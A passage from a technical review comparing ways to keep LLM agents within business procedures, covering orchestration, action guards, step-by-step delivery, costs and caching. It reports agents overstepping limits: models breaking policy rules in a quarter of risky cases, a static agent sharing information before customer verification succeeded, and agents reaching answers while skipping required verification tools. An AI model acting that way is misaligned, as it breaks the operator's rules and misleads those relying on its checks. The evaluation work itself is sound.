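Newer models are also not always better at following instructions. GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, well after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did no better here without help. In McMillan's test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the required comment in 82% of functions, far more often than Opus 4.6. But it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that by default let it reason before answering, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement. In a quarter of its trials, Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing any code.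 A higher score on a public benchmark does not ensure that a new model follows each of a company's own rules more often, so a developer who switches models should test those rules again.

Leading models still break rules in difficult settings. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tested models with prompts that left out the facts needed to apply their rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano but still broke the rules in a quarter of the risky cases. Models that score high on easier tasks also stop doing so on harder ones, such as the banking tasks in τ³-bench.

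Outside control can also start to hurt performance as agents improve. For example, ToolGuard's faulty checks lowered Sonnet's success rate far more than GPT 5.4's. It is worth retesting guards after switching to a better model and removing those that now do more harm than good.

Whether to keep a check depends on how much harm a rare failure would do. Suppose an agent changes a basic economy booking in one of every 1,000 requests for such a change, and its successor does so in one of every 10,000. Over 100,000 requests, the expected number of forbidden changes falls from 100 to ten. Ten failures might not justify any extra code if the rule were about the tone of a reply, but a few lines in front of `update_reservation_flights` would block all ten forbidden changes, provided that the fare in the database is correct and the agent has no other way to change the flights.

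## Why controlled comparisons reach different verdicts

Dennis and colleagues found that a model did better with the whole procedure in its prompt than under an external controller, while Kang and colleagues found that a model did far worse with the whole procedure in its prompt than with an external tracker. Each study used one model throughout, so a difference between models can't explain either result. But the two studies changed different parts of the system and defined success differently. Three other experiments that also vary what decides the next step help show which of those differences matter.

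### Translating COBOL with code or a model in charge

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* comes closest to changing only the control flow. Its agents translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. In one version, code applies the model's edits, validates the result and runs the tests in a fixed order, with a limit on retries. In the other, the model chooses which tools to use, in what order, whether to retry and when to stop. Both versions had the same prompts, tools and settings, and worked on a standard suite of 382 COBOL programs.

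The researchers measured accuracy as the share of a program's tests on which the translation gave the same output as the original. They also counted fully correct runs, in which the translation ran without errors and passed every test. To measure the worst case, they ran each program repeatedly and took the 5th percentile of its accuracy.

| Model | Mean accuracy, fixed | Mean accuracy, model control | Fully correct runs, fixed | Fully correct runs, model control | 5th percentile, fixed | 5th percentile, model control |
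|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

Fixed control had higher mean accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but model control had a higher share of fully correct runs with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the share of runs that failed was 9.0% under fixed control and 6.3% under model control, a 30% reduction.

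Both results can be true if model control fails less often but more badly. If a run fails exactly when it misses at least one test, the average accuracy of the failed runs follows from the table:

1 − (1 − mean accuracy) / (1 − share of fully correct runs)

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this gives 66% under fixed control and 43% under model control. The pattern is the same for Claude (65% and 56%) and Grok (70% and 55%). On these figures, someone who needs a working program would therefore prefer model control, but someone who plans to repair the failures by hand might prefer fixed control, because it leaves more failures with less to fix in each.

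It is hard to say how much of this is chance. The paper doesn't report significance tests, confidence intervals or the number of runs per program. With one run per program, the 2.7-point gap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. With five independent runs, the margin would be about 1.7 points. All three models favour the same side on each measure, but three independent results would agree by chance on any one measure a quarter of the time.

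The paper's count of passed tests doesn't decide the matter either. It reports totals of 9,006 for fixed control and 8,986 for model control, although the rows above them add up to 9,084 and 9,029. Either way, the difference is below 1%.

According to the abstract, which omits the success rates, fixed control improved worst-case robustness and reduced variability across runs. The table supports the first claim, but the improvements at the 5th percentile are small (0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points). The evidence for the second claim is weaker. One way to measure variability is the gap between a model's mean and its 5th percentile. Only Grok's gap was clearly smaller under fixed control, at 1.0 points compared with 1.7 under model control. Claude's gap was 0.7 points under fixed control and 0.8 under model control, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was slightly larger under fixed control, at 0.7 compared with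 0.6.

A possible reason is that the order of steps already varied little. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a study of six models on 19 tasks in which agents tended to call tools in the same order on every run but with different arguments. If COBOL agents behave the same way, most of the variation is in the code the model writes, and fixing the order of steps doesn't remove it.

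The higher success rate under model control could also be due to the model having unlimited retries and using several times as many tokens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such systems, warns that a comparison no longer isolates one component if the token budget changes at the same time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one more attempt that repaired three in ten failures would have cut the fixed version's failure rate from 9.0% to 6.3%, level with the model-controlled version. The experiment is good evidence that control flow made little difference to the quality of these translations, but weak evidence that either design is better.

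### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

The COBOL agents had the same instructions regardless of what controlled the workflow, but in *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) varied how much of the procedure the model received. They used 13 business procedures from SOP-Bench and four models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. They ran 15,475 trials, one for each combination of task, model and experimental condition.

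In the first arm, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the second, a server held the procedure and the agent worked through it.

1. The agent calls a tool named `run_sop` and receives the first step.
2. It carries out the step, usually by calling another tool.
3. It reports a structured result for the step.
4. The server records the result and releases the next step.

The server releases the steps in a fixed sequence. It doesn't choose branches based on tool results, a feature Schabert and Peters leave for future work. If a step is "escalate the case unless it has been resolved", the model decides whether to escalate.

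The evaluation covered both the answers and whether the agent had done the work. A run counted as adherent if the agent called at least half the tools expected for its task. A correct answer counted as grounded if the run was also adherent. The table covers 12 procedures because the thirteenth branches too widely for this measure.

| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure | Adherent runs, one step | Grounded answers, whole procedure | Grounded answers, one step | Change in all correct answers |
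|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Giving the models their instructions one step at a time made all of them follow the instructions more closely, but the three larger models gave fewer correct answers. Some of the lost correct answers were ones the models had reached without doing the checks. For Kimi, these account for 2.1 points of the 3.8-point drop.

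On the procedure for vetting business customers, the verdict depends on whether a correct answer counts when the model skipped the required checks. With the whole procedure in the prompt, Kimi answered 71 of 90 cases correctly, but it skipped the verification tools in 34 of those, which leaves 37. When it was given one step at a time, it answered only 54 correctly, but it used the tools in all of them. A bank that has to show a regulator that it made the checks would count only the verified answers, where the step-by-step version leads by 54 to 37.

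Schabert and Peters argue that the small model, Ministral, improved because it no longer had to work out a procedure from a long document. Ministral could carry out individual steps but often lost track of the overall procedure, and the server removed that problem. About two-thirds of its gain in grounded answers came from cases it had already answered correctly without the checks, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

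The effects on individual procedures also varied widely around the average. Step-by-step delivery raised grounded accuracy by 40 points on detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure when it was in their prompts. It lowered grounded accuracy by 22 points on classifying videos and by 14 on one version of detecting referral fraud. Both of these procedures depend on decision trees, and Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead.

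A model that receives one step at a time also can't compensate for a badly written procedure. In pilot runs on customer complaints, two steps led the model to test for "escalated" before "resolved", and step-by-step delivery scored 14 points lower than putting the whole procedure in the prompt. The gap shrank to 4 points after an optimizing agent reversed the order of the tests. Schabert and Peters made such corrections before the main experiment and used the corrected text in both arms. But they found the errors only from step-by-step runs, so the procedures may suit the step-by-step arm better.

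Schabert and Peters use a lenient measure of adherence that ignores the order of calls, their arguments and whether the agent used the results. When they required *every* expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence for two of the larger models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They argue that the benchmark can't support this stricter test because it doesn't list the tools each task requires, and deriving the list from successful runs in one arm makes the other arm look worse. The experiment therefore shows that the larger models skipped whole procedures less often with step-by-step delivery, but not that they followed them more completely.

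They also acknowledge that the second arm combines shorter instructions, a server that withholds later steps, and extra advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. They propose an arm in which the agent receives one step at a time but can request any other step. This would show whether the benefit comes from the shorter text or the enforced order.

### Scoring the exact sequence of calls

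*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that chooses branches itself with one for which code chooses them. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 customer-support conversations about telecom service, online shopping and loan applications. The static agent has the whole procedure in its prompt, with branches written as if-then statements, and can call every tool. The dynamic agent has only the current step and that step's tools. After each tool call, code tests the result against conditions such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`, then replaces the prompt and tools with those of the next step.

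The scoring is much stricter than in *One Step at a Time*. A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of call arguments that are correct. Each test case has up to three versions: one where everything works, one where a tool fails, and one where the customer lacks necessary information. In the last two, the agent should stop before any step that depends on what is missing.

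| Model | All works, static | All works, dynamic | Tool fails, static | Tool fails, dynamic | Information missing, static | Information missing, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.326 | 0.816 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.504 | 0.285 | 0.776 | 0.240 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.332 |

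When everything works, the two GPT models score the same with either design. The dynamic design improves their scores only in conversations where something goes wrong. In one example, a server error prevents the agent from verifying a telecom customer, who then asks about an outage in her area. The procedure forbids later steps until verification succeeds, but the static agent tells her about the outage anyway. The dynamic agent replies that it has no tool for her request.

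The dynamic agent is bound to do well in such cases, because it can't call a tool it doesn't have. Hiding tools in Agent Script gives the same protection, and a developer could also hide tools from an agent that has the whole procedure in its prompt. Balaji and colleagues did not test that combination, so their results don't show whether the shorter prompt or the coded branches also helped. The designs tied in undisturbed conversations, which suggests that, for the GPT models, most of the dynamic agent's advantage came from the missing tools.

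The score also treats all extra calls alike. An agent scores zero whether it tells an unverified customer about a local outage, which is probably harmless, or approves a loan for one, which is not. An agent that stops early has fewer calls to get right, which may be why GPT-4o mini scored higher under the dynamic design when a tool failed (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718).

All four models date from 2024, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of how much current models would gain. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which runs the dynamic design in its clients' contact centres.

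### What each comparison changed

The table lists these three experiments alongside Dennis and colleagues' comparison and the reduced versions of PolicyGuide. In cells with two entries, the first describes the arm where the agent's model has the most control.

| Study | Who chooses the branch | What the model sees of the procedure | Do tools change anything? | How much order affects the score | Who scores |
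|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | The agent's model; a separate model call | All of it; one node | There are no tools | Loosely: did the conversation go through to a clear end? | Two model judges |
| COBOL study | The agent's model; code | The same prompt in both arms | Yes, files | Not at all | Tests of the translated program |
| Schabert and Peters | The agent's model in both arms, but a server fixes the sequence in the second | All of it; one step | No, results are prepared in advance | Not at all: only which tools ran | A program that checks answers and tool names |
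| Balaji and colleagues | The agent's model; code | All of it; one step | No, results are prepared in advance | Completely: one misplaced call scores zero | A program that compares tool calls |
| Kang and colleagues, reduced versions | The agent's model; the agent's model with advice from a verifier | The whole policy in every arm, with or without a graph | Yes, bookings and accounts | Not in pass^4, but fully in the telecom audit | A program that checks the final state; hand-written rules for the audit |

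The April and August studies disagree mostly because they tested different designs. Dennis and colleagues' controller took the rest of the procedure away from the agent, while Kang and colleagues' tracker left the whole policy in the agent's prompt and added advice. An airline could act on both results by keeping the procedure in the prompt and adding a tracker for the parts where order matters.

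The studies share one arm, in which the agent has a graph of the procedure in its prompt and nothing outside the agent to control it. Dennis and colleagues' version rarely failed, while Kang and colleagues' version completed no more permitted tasks than an agent without the graph. Scoring could explain much of this difference, because Dennis and colleagues' judge graded only the conversation, while τ²-bench checks the final state. The tasks and graph lengths also differed, so neither result can be used to predict how the other study's agent would have scored.

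Dennis and colleagues seem to contradict Balaji and colleagues more directly, since both studies compare giving the model the whole procedure with giving it one step at a time. But in Dennis and colleagues' study a model chose the branch, so the controller could take a wrong one, while Balaji and colleagues' controller always branched correctly if the tool result was right. Dennis and colleagues also had no failing tools. In the most comparable JourneyBench conversations, where everything works, GPT-4o did equally well with both designs. Step-by-step prompts therefore tied in Balaji and colleagues' study and lost in Dennis and colleagues', and the two studies used different models and scoring.

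Schabert and Peters provide some evidence that hiding the procedure from the model lowers accuracy even without routing calls. Their server never chose a wrong branch, yet the three larger models became less accurate, especially on decision trees. This fits Dennis and colleagues' claim that a capable model benefits from seeing the full procedure. It also fits the COBOL result, where both arms had the same prompt and nearly equal outcomes.

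Two studies also appear to conflict over whether control can replace a better model, but both found that it does not make a small model as good as a large one at ordinary cases. Balaji and colleagues say control can replace a better model, because GPT-4o mini with the dynamic design outscored GPT-4o with the static one, 0.649 to 0.564 on average. That advantage comes only from disturbed conversations. When everything works, the static GPT-4o outscores the dynamic GPT-4o mini, 0.871 to 0.718. In Schabert and Peters' experiment, Ministral with step-by-step delivery still gave fewer grounded answers than any larger model with the whole procedure in its prompt.

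One disagreement remains after these corrections. Step-by-step control improved how closely GPT-4o followed the procedure under JourneyBench's strict scoring, but it made GLM and Kimi slightly worse under Schabert and Peters' strictest measure. The two evaluations differ in their models, the tools available at each step and the quality of the answer key, and we can't tell from the existing data which of these is responsible.

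### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary visibility and branching separately. Crossing the two gives four designs, and researchers have already tested conditions similar to three of them.

| | The model names the next step | Code computes the next step |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole procedure in every prompt** | The in-prompt procedure | A program adds "You are now at step 5" to the full text |
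| **Current step only** | Close to Dennis and colleagues' orchestrated arm | Close to JourneyBench's dynamic agent |

Only the combination in the top right cell is untested, and it may be the most useful in practice because the model can look ahead while code tracks the current step.

Half the runs in each cell would also have an action guard, making eight arms. The guard should check the prerequisites of every tool call, including lookups, because JourneyBench's static agents often went wrong by continuing after a failed check. All arms need the same tools. If the step-by-step arms also lost access to later tools, as in JourneyBench, the experiment would again fail to separate the effects of visibility and blocking.

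Several other things have to stay the same:

- *The wording of the steps.* Schabert and Peters ran a side study with DeepSeek in which rewriting informal procedures with exact tool names, thresholds and words such as MUST raised accuracy from 61% to 83%. This is a much larger effect than they found on average for the way of delivering the text.
- *How the model names a step.* In both left-hand cells, the agent should output the next step along with its reply. A separate routing call in only one of them would add another difference.
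- *The budget.* Every arm needs the same limit on tokens and retries, which the COBOL comparison lacked.
- *How customers consent.* The simulated customer should confirm with a recorded click in the main experiment, and a smaller follow-up could test consent in free text.

The tasks should include flight changes and phone repairs, so that some procedures consist of separate rules and others depend on order. They should also include forbidden requests, failing tools and missing information. Before any runs, people who don't know which conditions are being compared should list the required calls for each task and any order the calls must follow. Schabert and Peters call the lack of such a list the main gap in their work.

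A program would then score each run on outcome and process, and report both along with the rate of forbidden actions. With 200 tasks and four repeats, the eight arms come to 6,400 conversations for one model. Testing a strong model and a small one would take 12,800, fewer than Schabert and Peters ran. If about 80% of runs succeed and the effects are similar across tasks, the 95% margin of error for one model would be about 2 percentage points for each of the effects of visibility, branching and the guard, and about 4 points for how much more visibility matters when the model chooses the branch.

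That last comparison is the reason to cross the factors instead of removing one part at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that removing a component measures its contribution only with the rest of that particular system in place. The possible explanations predict different patterns:

- If hiding the procedure caused the extra failures in Dennis and colleagues' study, both "current step only" cells will do worse, whoever chooses the branch.
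- If the model's choice of branch caused them, both left-hand cells will do worse, however much of the procedure the model has.
- If a model chooses badly only when it lacks the rest of the procedure, the bottom left cell alone will do worse.
- If JourneyBench's gains came from withholding tools, the guard will remove most of the difference between the designs when a tool fails or information is missing.

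## What programmed control costs in flexibility, money and upkeep

In the experiments so far, agents mostly received requests that their procedures covered. Real customers also change their minds, answer questions out of order and ask about other things. Code that stops an agent from skipping a step can also stop it from adapting when customers do this. Each extra model call also costs money, and someone has to keep the code consistent with the policy.

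### A refund question during a booking change

Suppose the airline's agent has listed a new flight and asked the customer to confirm it, and the customer replies, "If I cancel instead, do I get a refund?" The designs described earlier handle this question differently.

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| In-prompt procedure | If the prompt includes the refund rules, the model can answer and then ask for the yes again. |
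| Program-run workflow | The program accepts only "yes", so it stops without changing anything. |
| LLM-routed workflow | The routing call has to choose "confirmed", "declined" or "wants another flight". None of them fits, and "declined" would end a change the customer may still want. |
| Action guard | The guard doesn't run, because answering a question changes no data. The model answers freely, whether or not the answer is right. |
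| Workflow tracker | PolicyGuide's verifier can leave the flight change at the confirmation step and open a second request for the cancellation, provided that the graph covers cancellations. |

A developer can add a refund branch to either kind of workflow, but the number of connections grows quickly. If customers can ask about refunds, baggage or seats at any of five steps, and each question needs a connection to the answer and another back, the graph needs 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 extra connections. A program can avoid most of them by treating a digression like a function call. It saves its position, runs a separate routine for that topic and returns, which takes three routines instead of 30 connections. A model still has to recognise the digression, and there will be no routine for a question that nobody expected.

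FlowAgent leaves digressions to the model. One answer in its sample procedure, `answer_out_of_workflow_questions`, has no preconditions, so the model can use it at any step.

### Simulated customers who leave the procedure

Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent on three kinds of behaviour that a procedure may not provide for:

- The customer changes the request, for example by choosing another time or cancelling.
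- The customer skips a step or goes back to an earlier one.
- The customer avoids the agent's question by changing the subject or asking something in return.

A model played the customer, and at random points the researchers added to its prompt an instruction to behave in one of these ways. Another model judged whether the customer achieved their main goals. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o as the agent. The prompt-only agent had the procedure in plain language and no controllers.

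| Dataset | Prompt only, ordinary customers | Prompt only, with digressions | FlowAgent, ordinary customers | FlowAgent, with digressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own (6 procedures) | 62.5% | 18.0% | 67.7% | 32.0% |
| STAR (24 procedures) | 40.2% | 4.6% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| SGD (26 procedures) | 34.6% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on every dataset, though Shi and colleagues call its decline "slight". That word better fits the share of subtasks completed on their own dataset, which fell from 85% to 75%. On each of the other two datasets, that share fell by 28 percentage points.

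The agents seem to have had more trouble finishing the task than answering the digression. In a separate test with the open model Qwen2-72B, the researchers judged single replies against a reference conversation. FlowAgent's replies to digressions passed 60% to 72% of the time, about as often as its replies to ordinary messages (64% to 69%). But over whole conversations, digressions lowered the same model's success rate from 44% to 30%, from 18% to 9% and from 31% to 8%. Shi and colleagues note that replies to digressions are easier to get right because they usually involve fewer conditions and tool calls. Some goals may also have become impossible, for instance if the simulated customer cancelled halfway through.

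FlowAgent did better than the prompt-only agent on all three datasets when customers digressed, so its controllers don't seem to have made it less flexible. But Shi and colleagues compared it only with other agents that had the procedure in their prompts, so they didn't test their plausible argument that coded graphs handle digressions badly. They also used old models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, and current ones may return to the main task more reliably.

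### A graph that grows during the task

A program could also add steps to its graph when it detects something unexpected. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, using a puzzle adapted from research on how children learn about causes. The agent places objects on a machine and must work out which ones activate it, and whether the machine needs all of those objects or any one of them. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after a set number of activations.

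Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the puzzle in three set-ups:

- *No graph.* The agent had only a description of the task.
- *Fixed graph.* The agent moved through four states: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating its hypotheses and verifying the answer.
- *Growing graph.* A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored the recent conversation from 0 to 10 for signs of four kinds of surprise. At a score of 6 or more, the program could add a state with instructions for that surprise and notify the agent.

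In the hardest version, with 50 trials per set-up, the agent answered correctly in 70% of trials with no graph, 68% with the fixed graph and 90% with the growing one.

The fixed graph helped the agent reason but also led it to answer too early more often. When agents activated the machine again after the rule changed, they found the new rule in 31 of 33 trials with the fixed graph and in 22 of 30 without a graph. But in 14 of its 50 trials, the fixed-graph agent triggered the change with its last activation and then submitted the old rule. This happened in three trials with the growing graph. Alderete and colleagues attribute the lower number to the notification that the rule had changed. How the notification would help is unclear, because they say agents in this situation had not yet seen any evidence of a change.

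The growing graph did not reliably help with two other surprises. When the order of the objects mattered, the agent scored 30% with the growing graph and 20% with no graph, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the machine worked only 70% of the time, all three set-ups scored between 73% and 77%. The monitor detected the unreliability in 77% of those trials, but the state it added did not help the agent deal with it.

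The designers had also written all four possible extensions in advance. An airline agent built this way could handle a refund question only if someone had prepared for refunds. The puzzle has no customer or policy, so its success rates are weak evidence about customer service, but it shows that a fixed graph can improve individual steps without improving the final result.

### Why control sometimes saves money and sometimes costs more

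Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens, so the model calls in a conversation cost about

calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

Putting the procedure in the prompt makes each call longer, while routing and checking add calls. Dennis and colleagues measured both effects at list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

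| Domain | Calls, in-prompt | Calls, orchestrated | Tokens, in-prompt | Tokens, orchestrated | Cost, in-prompt | Cost, orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 8.7 | 10.8 | 27,687 | 17,645 | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 6.9 | 9.4 | 21,429 | 12,517 | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 10.0 | 17.3 | 68,132 | 42,876 | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The in-prompt design cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation as the orchestrated design, although it made fewer calls. Its insurance calls averaged about 6,800 tokens, compared with 2,500 for the orchestrated design. The insurance procedure is about 4,000 tokens long, so over ten calls, resending it accounts for about 40,000 of the 68,000 tokens.

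The COBOL translation experiment had the opposite result. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* reports that a successful translation of a complex program often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens when the model controlled the workflow, and about 400,000 to 700,000 when code did. Programmed control cut token use by a factor of up to 3.5. The paper attributes the difference to repeated reasoning and open-ended retries. Repeated policy text can't explain it, because both versions had the same prompts.

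A few extra steps can have a large effect, because each call usually sends the whole conversation again. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens. After n steps, the model has processed

5,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, which is 275,000 after 10 steps and 1,050,000 after 20. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the tokens, so the model-controlled version may have used 3.5 times the tokens without taking anywhere near 3.5 times as many steps.

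The paper's dollar figures are harder to accept. For one category of programs, it estimates that each successful translation costs over $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control. But even if all 2.25 million tokens were output tokens, the total would be only about $34 at the list price Dennis and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the COBOL study. The estimates may cover more than one program or attempt. The ratio between the designs is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

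Checks by a second model always add calls. Kang and colleagues report that PolicyGuide's verifier ran 7.6 times per airline task, 7.4 times per retail task and 11.5 times per telecom task, adding $0.40, $0.34 and $0.56 per task to the cost of the agent itself. In Alderete and colleagues' puzzle, the agent with the growing graph cost 30% to 50% more than the agent with no graph, mainly because the monitor ran at every step.

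PolicyGuide also made conversations take 5.5 to 5.8 times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 to 194 seconds. If the verifier caused all of the delay, each of its calls took about 21 seconds. A customer might accept that delay by email, but not on the phone.

### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching can make much of the repeated text cheaper than these list prices. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal price.

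Dennis and colleagues don't mention a caching discount. With one, the insurance agent's 4,000-token procedure would be billed at full price on the first call and at a tenth of that on the other nine. The procedure would then cost as much as 7,600 full-price tokens instead of 40,000, saving about $0.10 per conversation. Ignoring any fee for storing the text, the in-prompt conversation would cost about $0.13, compared with $0.17 for the orchestrated one without caching.

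As Dennis and colleagues built it, the orchestrated agent would benefit less from caching. Each step's instructions come before the conversation, so when the step changes, the text from that point on no longer matches the cache, and the provider reprocesses the conversation at full price. A developer could move the changing instructions after the conversation, which would make the orchestrated version cheaper too, so it is unclear which design would cost less if both used caching well.

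The order of the text matters in other agents too. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in over 500 research sessions with 10,000-token system prompts. It recommends putting content that changes at the end of the system prompt and leaving tool results that change out of the cache. Caching everything gave less consistent benefits and sometimes made responses slower.

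Caching has already lowered PolicyGuide's costs. Between 86% and 88% of its verifier's input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the airline checks would have cost more than twice as much without caching. Output, which caching doesn't reduce, makes up about 70% of the verifier's remaining cost. The verifier writes 2,200 to 2,500 tokens per call to justify its decisions. Kang and colleagues suggest shorter output, a smaller verifier or less frequent checks, any of which might also lower accuracy.

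### The cost of one more success

A more expensive design can be worth its price if it prevents enough failures. The cost of one extra success is

extra cost per conversation / increase in success rate

In the insurance domain, the in-prompt design cost $0.049 more per conversation and avoided 12 failures per 100, so each avoided failure cost $0.049 / 0.12, or about $0.41. The table shows the same calculation for the other domains and for PolicyGuide, whose gains are measured as average success on a single attempt.

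| Change of design | Domain | Extra cost per conversation | Extra successes per 100 | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated to in-prompt | Travel | $0.026 | 12.5 | $0.21 |
| Orchestrated to in-prompt | Zoom | $0.022 | 8.5 | $0.26 |
| Orchestrated to in-prompt | Insurance | $0.049 | 12.0 | $0.41 |
| No tracker to PolicyGuide | Telecom | $0.56 | 48.2 | $1.16 |
| No tracker to PolicyGuide | Airline | $0.40 | 13.5 | $2.96 |
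| No tracker to PolicyGuide | Retail | $0.34 | 0.9 | About $38 |

These prices are rough estimates. Given the margin of error in the failure rates, the true insurance price could be from about $0.27 to $0.82. With caching, the in-prompt design might be cheaper as well as more successful, leaving no price to calculate. The retail gain is so small that it could be zero.

The telecom fee is based on 40 tasks, while the gain is based on all 114. On those 40 tasks, average success rose by 39 percentage points, which gives $1.42. PolicyGuide's figures also exclude any change in the agent's own costs, such as the tokens it uses to read the verifier's guidance.

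If an employee spends ten minutes handling a failed conversation at $30 an hour, the failure costs $5. PolicyGuide would then pay for itself in the telecom and airline domains but not in retail, provided customers accept the delay.

The calculation also depends on how often customers ask for something forbidden. Nearly half of the airline benchmark's tasks are forbidden requests, and PolicyGuide raised average success on them from 86.5% to 97.9%. If only one live request in 100 were forbidden, the tracker would prevent one such failure in about 880 conversations, at a cost of about $350. It would also help with permitted requests, but ToolGuard's code checks are a cheaper option for an airline that mainly wants to prevent forbidden changes. They reached 96.9% on the same tasks without calling a model during the conversation, although they also blocked many permitted changes. A better-tested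 code guard could keep most of that benefit at almost no running cost.

### Changing a sentence, changing the code

None of these prices include developers' time, which the COBOL study acknowledges as a gap in its own estimates. If a graph saves $0.05 per conversation and a developer costs $600 a day, the airline needs 12,000 conversations to recover the cost of each day spent on the graph.

How much work a change takes depends on how the developer has written the procedure. Dennis and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 developers that included a complaint that, with the LangChain framework, a single change meant "traversing seven layers of code". The complaint is about one framework's abstractions, so it doesn't apply to a short guard in plain Python.

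Suppose the airline decides to let basic economy customers change flights within 24 hours of booking. If the procedure is in the prompt, someone adds a sentence. With a program or guard, a developer adds a condition, makes sure the code can read the booking time, and tests cases on both sides of the limit. With PolicyGuide, the graph needs a new branch, and someone has to check it against the policy.

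The sentence is quicker to write but harder to test. A coded condition always gives the same result for the same booking, so a few tests can establish what happens at 23 and 25 hours. A new sentence can change how the model follows the rest of the prompt. For example, Anand and Chattaraj found that just sorting the instructions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. The developer has to run many conversations to detect rare failures. At the in-prompt insurance price, the 3,000 conversations that the rule of three requires to bound the failure rate at 0.1% would cost about $670 for each version of the prompt.

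### When the policy and the code disagree

Most designs with outside control contain the policy at least twice, once in the agent's prompt and once in code, a checklist or a graph. If the airline changes only one copy, the agent can fail in two ways:

- *Only the prompt changes.* The agent tells a basic economy customer that she can change her flight, and the guard blocks the change.
- *Only the guard changes.* The agent still refuses the request. It never proposes the call, so the new rule in the guard has no effect.

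The airline would probably find the first error sooner, because blocked calls appear in its logs. The second looks like an ordinary refusal.

If someone updated only the policy text or only the graph in PolicyGuide, the verifier would receive conflicting instructions. Kang and colleagues did not test how it would handle them.

Generating the code or graph from the policy makes updates faster but can introduce errors. For example, the *PolicyGuard* checklist allowed gold members three free bags instead of four. PolicyGuide's automatic checks on a graph's structure would not catch an error like this. Kang and colleagues warn that generated graphs may copy mistakes from the policy or add restrictions it doesn't contain. They recommend that the policy's owners review each graph before use, so every regeneration needs another review.

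Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can reduce running costs but makes updates harder. Dennis and colleagues cite their companion paper, in which a small model trained on a procedure was competitive in quality with a LangGraph orchestrator at 1/462 to 1/128 of the cost. But the procedure is then stored in the model's weights, where nobody can edit it as text or code, so a new fare rule requires new training examples and another round of testing.

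### When the model changes

An agent's behaviour can also change when the policy stays the same. If an airline switches models but keeps the same prompt, it may get both improvements and new problems, as McMillan's results for two versions of Claude Opus suggest.

Coded branches don't have this problem. A test for basic economy gives the same answer whichever model runs the conversation. PolicyGuide's airline results suggest that graphs may also transfer between models, although Kang and colleagues tested only graphs written by GPT 5.4.

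The parts of a controller that call a model still need retesting when the model changes. In the growing-graph experiment, the program added a state when Haiku's score reached 6 out of 10. If a newer model scored the same conversations one point lower on average, the program would miss some surprises it used to detect, even with the same code and threshold.

Developers can postpone such changes by requesting a specific dated version of a model, as Dennis and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once the provider retires that version, developers have to rerun the tests on its replacement.
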